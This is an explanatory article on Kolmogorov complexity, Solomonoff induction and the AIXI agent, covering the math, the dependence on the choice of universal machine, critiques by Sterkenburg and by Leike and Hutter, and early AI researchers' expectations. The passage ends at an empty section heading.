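# Algorithmic information theory and the expectations it set for general AI

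## What are Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction?

Algorithmic information theory is a branch of mathematics and computer science that measures the information in a string of data by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This length is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Even a long string holds little information if a short program can produce it. Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction based on the same idea. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and combines their predictions of what comes next, giving shorter programs more weight. Researchers later extended it from prediction to action in AIXI, an idealised agent. For several decades, a small group of them regarded the theory as a formal description of general intelligence.

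Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the central definition independently. Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name, wanted a general theory of inductive reasoning. He circulated a first report in 1960 and published a fuller account in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), whose abstract admitted that it contained few rigorous results. Kolmogorov had worked on information theory and randomness. His 1965 paper, which appeared in English as *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968), added an algorithmic definition of information to the older combinatorial and probabilistic ones. Chaitin followed in 1969, and Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's part of the theory mathematically rigorous around 1970. The complexity measure is named after Kolmogorov,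 although Solomonoff had it first. According to Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, Solomonoff needed the measure only as a step towards prediction, and his papers drew little attention until Kolmogorov began citing them in 1968.

### Programs and shortest descriptions

A program, in this theory, is a finite string of 0s and 1s that a machine reads as instructions. The machine is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that with the right program they can imitate any other. (A laptop would be universal if its memory never ran out.) Fix one universal machine U, and write |p| for the length of a program p in bits and U(p) for what the machine prints when it runs p and halts. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is then

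K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

Counting how often each digit appears will not distinguish the first million decimal digits of pi from a million throws of a fair ten-sided die. But a few lines of code can generate the digits of pi, and telling the program to stop after a million takes only about 20 more bits, so the complexity of the string is at most a few thousand bits. Each digit from the die carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, and the shortest program for a million of them will almost certainly be one that contains the whole string, at about 3.32 million bits.

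"Almost certainly" follows from a count. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs that are more than 20 bits shorter than n. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) extend the idea to infinite sequences. In a random one, the complexity of the first N bits never drops more than a fixed constant below N. Older information theory could not express this about a single object, as K(x) does, because Claude Shannon's entropy is a property of a source that could have emitted many different messages.

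No program can compute K. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. But that second program would be only some thousands of bits long, so the string it printed would have a complexity far below a billion bits, which is a contradiction. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, point out that even a function that stays within a constant of K is impossible to compute, and that any computable method for certifying that strings are complex can do so only up to some fixed level of complexity.

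K(x) can be approximated from above. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes how to do this by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. That length can only fall, and it eventually reaches K(x). Nobody can tell in general when this has happened, because shorter programs may still be running and no general method can decide whether they will ever stop. This is Alan Turing's halting problem, to which *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) traces the difficulty.

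### How much the choice of machine matters

All these lengths depend on U. The invariance theorem limits the dependence. If V is some other machine, a programmer can write an interpreter for V that runs on U, much as the usual Python interpreter is a program in C. Put the interpreter in front of any program for V and U will print what V would have printed. Therefore

Kᵤ(x) ≤ Kᵥ(x) + c

for every string x, where c is the length of the interpreter and has nothing to do with x. Solomonoff called the added prefix the "translation instructions" from one machine to the other. The same argument works in the opposite direction with a different constant, so any two universal machines agree on the complexity of every string to within a fixed number of bits.

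Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could pick out one machine as the right one without being arbitrary. According to Bauwens and colleagues, he expected complexities measured on reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of *War and Peace* well defined for practical purposes. His estimate was only about reasonable machines, but the theorem covers all universal machines. One can build a universal machine on which the single-bit program "0" prints *War and Peace* and every other program starts with a 1, which gives the novel a complexity of one bit on that machine.

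*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) separates two readings of "up to a constant", a phrase common in this literature. If we fix two machines and then consider longer and longer strings, the difference between the two complexities per symbol approaches zero, because a fixed constant is spread over more symbols. But if we fix the string first and then choose the machines, the difference can be arbitrarily large. The second case applies to anyone who wants to know how simple a particular hypothesis or data set is.

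### The universal prior and a prediction with numbers

Bayesian statistics starts by assigning each hypothesis a prior probability. When data arrive, it multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales the results to sum to one. This update rule does not specify the priors. Solomonoff proposed using programs as the hypotheses and setting their priors by length. A program of n bits gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

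His 1960 version ran into an arithmetical snag. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, so if every string counts as a program, the weights at each length add up to one and the weights over all lengths add up to infinity. The usual repair is to allow only programs that mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. The weights then total at most one, and they acquire a natural meaning. Feed the machine coin tosses in place of a program: 2⁻ⁿ is the chance that the tosses happen to spell out one particular program of n bits. The universal prior M(x), in the form that Gács and Vitányi give, is the chance that a universal machine running on coin tosses prints something that begins with x:

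M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum includes only the part of each program that the machine must read to print x, so that nothing is counted twice. The probability that y follows x is the ratio M(xy)/M(x), and predicting by that ratio is Solomonoff induction. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue for the method at length and present it as a combination of algorithmic information theory and Bayesian statistics.

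Suppose, as a toy example, that only three programs fit the data so far, and they are 3, 5 and 10 bits long. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024, which add up to 161/1024. Each program's posterior probability is its weight divided by that total; *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives the same formula for the general case. The 3-bit program predicts that the next bit will be a 1 and the other two predict a 0, so the forecast probability of a 1 is 128/161, or 79.5%. The next bit turns out to be a 0.

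| Program | Weight | Share before | Forecast | Share after the 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 79.5% | 1 | 0% |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 19.9% | 0 | 97.0% |
| 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0.6% | 0 | 3.0% |

The program with the most weight is now ruled out. The two that remain keep their old weights, rescaled to sum to 1, so no separate decision about what to believe instead is needed. The odds of the 10-bit program against the 5-bit one stay at 1 to 32 until their predictions differ. In full Solomonoff induction, infinitely many programs fit any data, but the short ones carry most of the weight. Gács and Vitányi note that −log₂ M(x) stays close to the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x, so predicting with only the shortest program gives much the same result as combining all of them.

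The arbitrary choice of machine also affects these probabilities. A constant number of bits becomes a constant factor, so ten bits is a factor of about a thousand. With enough data from a computable source, any two universal priors make nearly the same predictions. But Sterkenburg stresses that the invariance theorem does not guarantee this, and that for any two universal priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

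### What a wrong guess can cost

The main guarantee in the theory takes two lines to prove and uses log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor assigned to what occurred. With logarithms to base 2, a predictor that assigned 80% to the actual outcome has a loss of 0.32 bits, and one that assigned it 1% has a loss of 6.64 bits. Because probabilities multiply over a sequence, log losses add, so the total loss on a sequence x is −log₂ μ(x), where μ(x) is the probability the predictor assigned to the whole sequence. Regret is how much greater one predictor's loss is than another's on the same data.

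Let ξ be a mixture of many predictors, ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ μᵢ(x), with positive weights that sum to at most one. Pick out any one predictor μ in the mixture, with weight w. No term in the sum is negative, so

ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x), and therefore

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + log₂(1/w).

For a sequence of any length, the mixture's total loss exceeds μ's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is μ's weight in the mixture. If μ has a program of 100 bits, its weight is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the regret is at most about 100 bits, which averages to a ten-thousandth of a bit per prediction over a million predictions. The bound also means that if some 100-bit program predicts a sequence of bits perfectly, the mixture can give the true outcome a probability of one half or less at most about 100 times, since each such prediction adds at least one bit of loss.

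The same calculation applies to the three-program example. The 5-bit program started with a share of 32/161, so the mixture's regret could be at most log₂(161/32), or 2.33 bits. The surprise accounted for 2.29 of those bits. If the 5-bit program is right from then on, the mixture can lose only 0.04 more bits in total, however long the sequence runs.

The proof assumes nothing about where the data come from, but adding an assumption gives a stronger result. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that if a sequence is drawn from an unknown but computable probability distribution P, the expected squared errors of the universal prior's forecasts add up to a finite total over an infinite sequence, and this total is roughly the complexity of P. Gács and Vitányi illustrate this with a sequence in which every second bit comes from the binary expansion of pi and the rest are random. The forecasts approach certainty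 on the bits of pi and a probability of one half on the random bits, so the method learns which part of the data has a pattern.

The regret bound's usefulness depends on the size of the constant. A hundred bits is negligible, but for a predictor whose code fills a megabyte, the bound is about eight million bits, which is uninformative on any smaller data set. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland defend the theory in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), but concede that the constants become large against specialised methods that exploit background knowledge. They propose measuring program length on a machine that already has access to whatever information the learner has. A predictor can then beat Solomonoff induction only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data.

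The proof works for any positive weights, whether or not they favour short programs. Sterkenburg concludes that the result comes from the breadth of the mixture and that Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations, adds little. This seems mostly right. The weights must sum to at most one, so all but finitely many hypotheses must have tiny weights. Giving the larger weights to short programs is sensible, but the theorem does not show that it is the correct choice, and which programs are short depends on the choice of machine.

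### Why a predictor is also a compressor

Loss here is measured in bits, which correspond to bits of storage. If a predictor's total loss on a file is 1,000 bits, arithmetic coding can use its predictions to store the file in about 1,000 bits. It does this by representing the entire file as one number between 0 and 1.

The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it according to the predictor's first forecast. Suppose the forecast gives 0 a probability of 1/4 and 1 a probability of 3/4. The encoder assigns the bottom quarter of the interval to 0 and the rest to 1. The first bit of the message is 1, so the encoder keeps the part from 0.25 to 1. The predictor then gives 0 a probability of 1/3, and the second bit is 0, so the encoder keeps the bottom third of that part, from 0.25 to 0.5. After each bit, the width of the interval equals the probability the predictor has given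 to the message so far, here 1/4. The encoder transmits the message by naming a range of binary fractions that lies inside the interval. The fractions that begin 0.01 in binary fill this interval exactly, so the code is "01". Its length of two bits equals the sum of the log losses on the two symbols, 0.415 and 1.585. When no such range fits the interval exactly, rounding adds a bit or two for the whole message, however long it is. The receiver runs the same predictor, gets the same forecasts, and retraces the same intervals to recover the message.

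Any code in which no codeword is the start of another can also be turned into a predictor, because it defines a probability distribution that assigns 2⁻ⁿ to a message whose codeword has n bits. Lowering log loss is therefore equivalent to shortening the compressed file, and regret can also be read as the number of extra bits in the file.

Every predictor therefore prefers "simple" data, in the sense of data with short codewords under its own code. Sterkenburg and Ebtekar and colleagues both make this point, though they disagree about most of the important questions here. Calling one string more compressible than another without naming a compressor is like calling it more probable without naming a distribution. The universal prior was meant to avoid this dependence by using all programs at once, but it does so only up to the same constant.

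Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle is a practical statistical method drawn from the same source. It chooses the model that minimises the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the data given the model. A polynomial that passes through every data point leaves nothing more to describe, but its coefficients take many bits to write down. A straight line takes fewer bits, but more are then needed to describe how far the data points fall from it. According to Gács and Vitányi, Rissanen traced the idea to Solomonoff's work. Statisticians replace "all programs" with a limited family of models and codes to make the calculation feasible.

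### Why no computable predictor can be universal

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable predictor can eventually learn every pattern that a computer could generate. A universal predictor should presumably learn all such patterns, but nobody can use one that isn't computable. Putnam was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, whose inductive logic sought a formula for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. He argued that such a formula would amount to a design for a "cleverest possible" learning machine, which cannot exist.

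Putnam's original proof was somewhat involved, but *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, by Sterkenburg, gives a simpler version. For any computable predictor of bits, it constructs a sequence that the predictor handles badly. The first bit is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. Each later bit is chosen by the same rule, after the predictor has been given all the earlier bits. The sequence is computable because the predictor is computable and the rule is simple. The predictor never gives the true next bit a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least one bit per symbol. A program only slightly longer than the predictor's own code gets every symbol right, so the predictor's regret relative to that program grows without limit.

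Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains all the real numbers. The argument also applies to a mixture over all computable predictors. Such a mixture meets the first condition, by the regret bound, so it must fail the second. Solomonoff noted in 1964 that one of his own proposals, a mixture of this kind, was not computable.

One of Putnam's examples was a law under which the prime-numbered positions are red. He argued that existing scientific methods could establish such a law if it held, so a reconstruction of those methods should be able to as well. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider a law of that kind, and he wanted to deal only with laws in which each outcome depends on a limited stretch of preceding outcomes. The weak point in Putnam's case was his claim that ordinary scientific method passes both tests by keeping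 a list of the theories people have proposed and using the first one that still fits the data. Sterkenburg, following earlier work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, replies that this works only because the theories are supplied from outside the method. Any supply that includes every computable hypothesis is itself uncomputable, so a scientist working from a list is in the same position as a Bayesian with a prior.

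Solomonoff induction keeps the first condition and gives up the second. The universal prior M(x) can still be approximated from below by running all programs in parallel and adding a program's weight to a running total whenever its output begins with x. The total only rises, and it tends to M(x). Some programs print x and then never print another symbol, so the predicted probabilities of 0 and 1 can sum to less than one. This bothered Solomonoff, who rescaled them for the rest of his life.

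A forecast, however, is a ratio of two such totals. Both rise at unpredictable moments, so the ratio can move either way, and an estimate based on more computation may be further from the truth than the one before it. Mathematicians call such a quantity limit-computable, meaning that a computation produces a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right value, but no one can know at any stage that they have settled. Sterkenburg uses a second diagonal construction to show that the forecasts cannot be approximable from below either. If they were, one could feed the predictor 1s until the approximation showed that it gave another 1 a probability above one half, then feed it a 0 and start again. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet the predictor would forever keep giving 1 a probability above one half just before a 0.

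Supporters and critics agree on these facts but disagree about how serious they are. In *A General System for Machine Learning*, Vitányi credits Solomonoff with partly solving the old problem of where priors come from, because one universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions. He adds the caveat that this distribution is incomputable. Gács and Vitányi call it fair to criticize the formula for belonging to a different category from the computable sources it predicts, but they accept the formula as an ideal to guide practice. Sterkenburg thinks the sensible conclusion is that there is no universal prediction method.

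Getting a forecast requires stopping the computation at some point and using the current guess. If a computable rule determines when to stop, however late, the rule and the computation together form a computable predictor. Putnam's recipe then produces a sequence that a short program can generate but that this predictor predicts no better than a coin flip would.

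## What is AIXI, and is it a sound definition of ideal intelligence?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that predicts by Solomonoff induction and acts to maximise its future reward. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 to try to specify the problem of AI as a whole. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) explained why he thought AI needed such a definition. With unlimited computing power, playing perfect chess would be trivial, but driving a car would not, because nobody had specified exactly what a driving program should compute. AIXI ignores how much computation it would need, and no computer can run it.

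### The agent loop and the AIXI equation

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In each round k, the agent sends an action aₖ to its environment, which returns a percept eₖ, made up of an observation and a reward rₖ. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of m rounds. Its policy is the rule for choosing each action from the history so far. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the example of guessing how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and a correct guess earns $1. Guessing one head every time is best if the coins are fair, but a good learner would notice if they were biased and change its guess.

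If the agent knew the probabilities that govern its environment, standard decision theory would give it the best policy. Hutter's step was to put a universal prior in place of the unknown probabilities. Each candidate environment is a program q that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts, and the candidates combine into the mixture

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−|q|), summed over the programs q that print e₁…eₘ on input a₁…aₘ.

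AIXI's action in round k is then

aₖ = argmax{aₖ} Σ{eₖ} max{aₖ₊₁} Σ{eₖ₊₁} … max{aₘ} Σ{eₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ),

where the braces show what each maximum or sum ranges over.

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The factor ξ is the probability of a complete history, and programs that contradict the percepts received so far contribute nothing to it. The bracket before it adds up the rewards still to come in that history. Each sum averages over what the environment might do next, and each maximum represents the agent choosing its best action given what it has seen by then. The argmax at the far left picks the first action of the best plan. After the next percept, the agent repeats the whole calculation.

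Suppose only two environment programs are possible, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits, and the agent can press a left or right button. The left button gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments. The right button gives no reward in the 3-bit environment and a reward of 1 in the 5-bit one. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 80% and 20% after rescaling. The agent acts for ten rounds.

| Plan | Total in the 3-bit environment | Total in the 5-bit environment | Weighted average |
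|---|---|---|---|
| Left every time | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Right first, then the better button | 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Left first, right second, then the better button | 4.5 | 9.5 | 5.5 |

AIXI presses right, although right will probably give no reward, because one press reveals which environment it is in. With only two rounds, pressing right first would have an expected reward of 0.8, compared with 1.0 for pressing left twice, so the agent would press left and never learn which environment it was in. With four rounds, the two choices have equal expected reward. The equation has no separate rule for exploring. Information is worth the extra reward it is expected to bring within the agent's lifetime, which depends on the prior.

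### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter went through definitions of intelligence by psychologists and distilled them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formal version gives a policy π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ,

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. They admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which keeps the sum finite.

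The weights express Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter defend them with a story about a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, handing it over if you say yes and keeping it if you say no. By the 13th note, "yes" is the intelligent answer, even if the stranger will, unknown to you, shoot you for saying it. A test of intelligence should therefore reward, on average, the choice that simple explanations of the evidence support.

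On this scale, an agent that acts at random scores badly, and so does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because chess is a single environment whose rules take many bits to state. If they took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the score. A simple learner that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher than both, and a longer memory or some planning would raise its score further. Legg and Hutter were unsure how a human would rank, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The measure cannot be computed exactly, and Legg and Veness noted in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building a practical test from it was not straightforward.

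AIXI has the highest Υ score. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations.

### What Hutter claimed for AIXI

Hutter's main claim in 2003 was that he expected AIXI to prove universally optimal, meaning that no other program could learn significantly faster, measured in rounds of interaction. He had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) used stronger language, describing the theory as apparently the first "sound and complete" mathematical theory of rational intelligence and calling the associated measure objective. Hutter compared the theory's standing in AI to that of string theory in physics and described existing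 AI methods as approximations to his theory.

Hutter also knew that the guarantees for prediction would not carry over to action. In one of his examples, the first action leads either to a reward of 1 forever or to 0 forever, and two environments differ in which action leads where. Any agent that does not know which environment it is in must fail completely in one of them. In another example, exactly one of N actions gives a reward, and the agent has no information about which. With a million actions, it takes about 20 bits to specify the right one. A predictor of a sequence with a 20-bit description loses only about 20 bits in total, but an agent may have to try nearly all million actions. Hutter concluded that useful bounds for agents could not depend on complexity alone.

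He worried less about the choice of universal machine. In the 2003 paper, he says AIXI depends on it "slightly" and counts it among the unimportant details.

### How a bad machine stops AIXI exploring

Hutter himself helped show that this was wrong. Leike and Hutter describe their results in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) as entirely negative. Adding one environment to the toy case is enough to show their central construction. In the new environment, left still gives a reward of 0.5, but pressing right once makes the reward zero in that round and every later one. If we choose a universal machine on which this environment has a 1-bit program, it gets 76% of the prior, the 3-bit environment gets 19%, and the 5-bit one gets 5%.

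Over ten rounds, trying right is now worth about 1.3, and pressing left throughout is worth 5. A longer lifetime would not change AIXI's choice, because each extra round adds only a seventh of a point to the value of trying right and half a point to the value of staying with left. All three environments give 0.5 for left, so what the agent sees while pressing it never changes the shares. If the 5-bit environment is the real one, AIXI gets only half of the available reward for its entire life.

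Leike and Hutter do this for any computable policy π and call the result a dogmatic prior. Their extra environment behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from π. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiply all the old weights by ε/2, where ε is a small number they choose. While the agent follows π, both parts make the same predictions, so the extra environment's share of the total weight stays at 1/(1+ε). Departing from π yields no reward in that environment, and future reward is on a scale from 0 to 1, so the expected reward for departing is at most the remaining share, ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore follows π whenever the expected future reward for doing so exceeds ε.

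The new machine can be very close to the old one by the usual standard. If ε is one thousandth, running the old machine's programs on the new machine takes about ten extra bits, a negligible constant for Kolmogorov complexity.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than random guessing. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. With the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right for as long as π does. Only an agent that cares solely about the next reward avoids this problem, because no later punishment can deter it.

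A Solomonoff predictor doesn't get stuck in this way, because it sees the next symbol whatever it forecast, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. A bad prior therefore adds only a finite amount to the predictor's log loss, and the data then correct it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out, however, that a badly chosen machine can make the finite number of errors arbitrarily large.

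### Which claims fell

The Legg–Hutter measure depends on the machine too. AIXI gets the highest score if it and the measure use the same machine. Leike and Hutter showed that if the machines differ, AIXI's score can come arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure uses a suitable machine.

Pareto optimality fails for a different reason. Every policy has it, whatever the choice of machine. If a rival policy dominated some policy π, there would be a history after which the two chose different actions. But some environment produces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does what π would do, and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program has to store only one finite history and one action. The rival does worse than π in it, and so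 does not dominate π. AIXI is therefore Pareto optimal, but so is an agent that acts at random. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's "nice optimality results".

One response is to look for a natural universal machine that would rule out the dogmatic ones. Markus Müller tried this in 2010 by treating the lengths of interpreters between machines as probabilities of moving from one machine to another and looking for a stable distribution, but none exists. Another idea is to require short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and some reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the question to how to choose the reference machine. The requirement might not help much anyway, because the interpreter for a dogmatic machine has to contain a description of π, and a policy such as "always press left" has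 a very short description.

### What survives

AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes. Its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth, although it may never learn how well other policies would have done. In some narrower classes of environment, a Bayesian agent does approach the best possible behaviour. The main example is ergodic Markov decision processes, in which no action permanently closes off any situation. There, the agent approaches the best behaviour if it looks further ahead as time goes on.

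Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI does not always learn to act optimally in the long run. For the class of all computable environments, the remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Tor Lattimore's 2013 agent BayesExp does this by interrupting its ordinary planning with phases in which it seeks as much information as possible. Averaged over time, its performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whichever universal machine defines the prior.

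*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves a related result for a simpler method. Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from the current posterior, follows the best policy for that environment over a stretch long enough to cover most of the future reward that counts, and then draws again. In the toy case with three environments, it draws the 5-bit one about once in 21 stretches and presses right. If that environment is the real one, the agent discovers this at once. In general, the expected gap between the method's future reward and the best achievable shrinks towards zero in every environment with positive prior weight.

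But if the environment with the permanent punishment is the real one, the same press leaves the agent punished forever. Leike and colleagues point out that once an agent is in a trap, all actions are equally bad and therefore equally optimal, so the agent still counts as asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent also has to try every trap, in case it leads to something valuable. Leike and colleagues prove a stronger result only for environments that allow recovery from mistakes. In those environments, the method's regret, measured in lost reward, becomes negligible per round.

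Exploration can also be wasteful in environments without traps. Suppose there are 101 slot machines. The first pays 0.99, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. A Bayesian agent with a suitably short horizon keeps playing the first machine and loses one point over 100 rounds. Thompson sampling tries about 50 machines before it finds the best one, and loses about 50 points. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reviews notions of optimality, rejects Pareto optimality as useless, and finds undesirable properties in the asymptotically optimal agents as well. Later work has extended the framework without solving this problem. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the reward sum with any continuous utility function and proves that an optimal policy exists, but it concedes that objective optimality is hard to prove for agents meant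 to succeed in so many environments.

### Sterkenburg's objections to the predictor

These failures come from acting under a prior, but AIXI's predictor is also open to question. Sterkenburg asks whether Solomonoff and Levin avoided the conflict between Putnam's two demands, that a prediction method succeed on every computable pattern and that it be computable. Their universal prior fails even a weaker version of these demands, which requires only that a computation can approach the method from below. The prior belongs to the class of hypotheses it mixes, all of which can be approached this way, but its forecasts fall outside that class. Moving to stronger machines, such as one that can solve the halting problem, doesn't help, because a diagonal argument applies at each level.

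A defender could call Solomonoff induction the best compromise between the two demands, but Sterkenburg answers that one could just as well say it meets neither. Anyone willing to give up computability could more simply use the mixture of all computable probability distributions. That mixture also converges to the right forecasts whenever the data come from a computable source, and its probabilities sum to one.

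The regret bound works for any positive weights, but his objection to the simplicity preference goes further. Suppose the universal machine is fed tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten instead of a fair coin. A program's probability then depends on how many heads it contains as well as on its length. Yet varying the machine still produces exactly the same set of priors. The same priors can therefore be written with or without giving short programs prominence. The proofs rely only on the inequality behind the regret bound, which holds however the priors are written.

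In an agent, the weights do matter because they determine which actions it ever tries, as the dogmatic prior shows. But no theorem singles out short programs as the ones to favour. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes a similar position on the Legg–Hutter measure. It welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the definition.

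### Can an incomputable ideal still guide?

Legg and Hutter answered the complaint about computability with an analogy to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no exploitable regularity, which nobody can check in full. If they defined it by a fixed set of tests instead, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter thought it better to define the concept cleanly and accept that every practical test is partial.

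The analogy with random sequences is a good reply to the objection that AIXI is incomputable, but it fails on the choice of universal machine. Switching machines changes the complexity of a sequence by at most a constant. The definition of randomness for infinite sequences allows for that constant, so the same sequences are random whichever machine is used. AIXI's behavior, however, can change completely even when the constant is only ten bits.

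*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) makes the current case for AIXI as the ideal. The paper, whose authors include Hutter and Legg, treats AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum of intelligence, which increasingly powerful systems can approach but never reach. It uses AIXI to set upper limits, for instance on how much any agent could learn from a given amount of data. Because AIXI is a learning algorithm, the paper compares it with a language model's architecture and training procedure, and requires that both have the same data. It argues that a specialised learner may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but that AIXI must eventually win as the set broadens towards all computable tasks. That guarantee concerns a measure of average performance over tasks, and Leike and Hutter's results imply that it holds only if the measure uses the same universal Turing machine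 as the agent. Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the measure literally, and they acknowledge a significant gap between the theory and current practice.

Sterkenburg doubts that "approximate the ideal" is usable advice. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and limit on computing time. Every approximation also lacks the one property that made the ideal attractive, its success on all computable patterns. The only advice left is to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks whether all the math was needed for that.

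AIXI still seems useful as a tool for analysis. The equation made it possible to prove that planning under a fixed prior can permanently stop an agent from exploring, a result that applies to Bayesian agents in general. Hutter also had a more modest defence available in 2003, which is that AIXI is optimal by construction in the sense statisticians often use when they call a slot machine strategy optimal because it maximises expected reward under an assumed prior. Leike and Hutter likewise allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only a relative one. To make it more than that, its defenders would have to justify the choice of a particular machine. In one such attempt, Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring programs on a machine that already has the learner's information.

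## What did researchers expect from the theory before deep learning?

The few people who worked on the theory in the six decades before 2015 mostly expected it to lead to machines with general intelligence, and some estimated when. The proofs that undermined the claim that AIXI is optimal date from that year. Solomonoff worked independently for most of his life, without a regular academic post. From about 2000, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Hutter and, later, Legg worked together at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland. These researchers largely agreed on the mathematics but agreed less on what would follow from it or how soon.

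### Learning arithmetic at Dartmouth

At the Dartmouth workshop, four years before he had the universal prior, Solomonoff (1956) described a machine that would learn arithmetic from worked examples in *An Inductive Inference Machine*. Each example was a small grid of symbols, and the machine had to fill in missing digits. After an "=" sign, the lower row of digits copied the upper one. After a "~" sign, the lower row swapped the 0s and 1s. The machine looked for small patterns that had never failed, such as a 1 with another 1 beneath it. The "~" examples broke that pattern, so the machine had to build larger patterns that included the sign, using pieces of patterns that had worked before. Solomonoff thought this step, "how to get new good ideas from old ones", was the heart of the AI problem.

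He worked through twenty problems on paper and noticed that the machine could get the right answer for the wrong reason. He wanted it to connect the "~" sign with swapping digits, but in some problems a compact pattern of neighbouring digits gave the same answer, and the machine selected that pattern instead. It would learn the intended connection only when a problem required it. The choice and order of problems therefore mattered a great deal, and he studied both for the rest of his life.

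Solomonoff admitted that the machine could learn only the most elementary arithmetic. With a richer set of operations, he expected such machines "ultimately" to prove theorems, play good chess and answer questions in English. He thought a machine that had learned to prove theorems would probably need no new methods to learn chess, and would be well suited to improving itself. He gave no dates, but other pioneers did. Open Philanthropy (2016) records that Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and that in 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good put "a really useful artificial brain" 13 to 30 years away.

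The paper won over Marvin Minsky, one of the workshop's organisers. *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, a biography by Solomonoff's widow, Grace Solomonoff (2026), quotes Minsky as recalling that he had been trying to make neural networks learn until Solomonoff's symbolic scheme "completely replaced" that approach. But most AI researchers turned to logic and hand-written rules, and probability remained unpopular in the field until the mid-1980s.

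### Solomonoff's milestones

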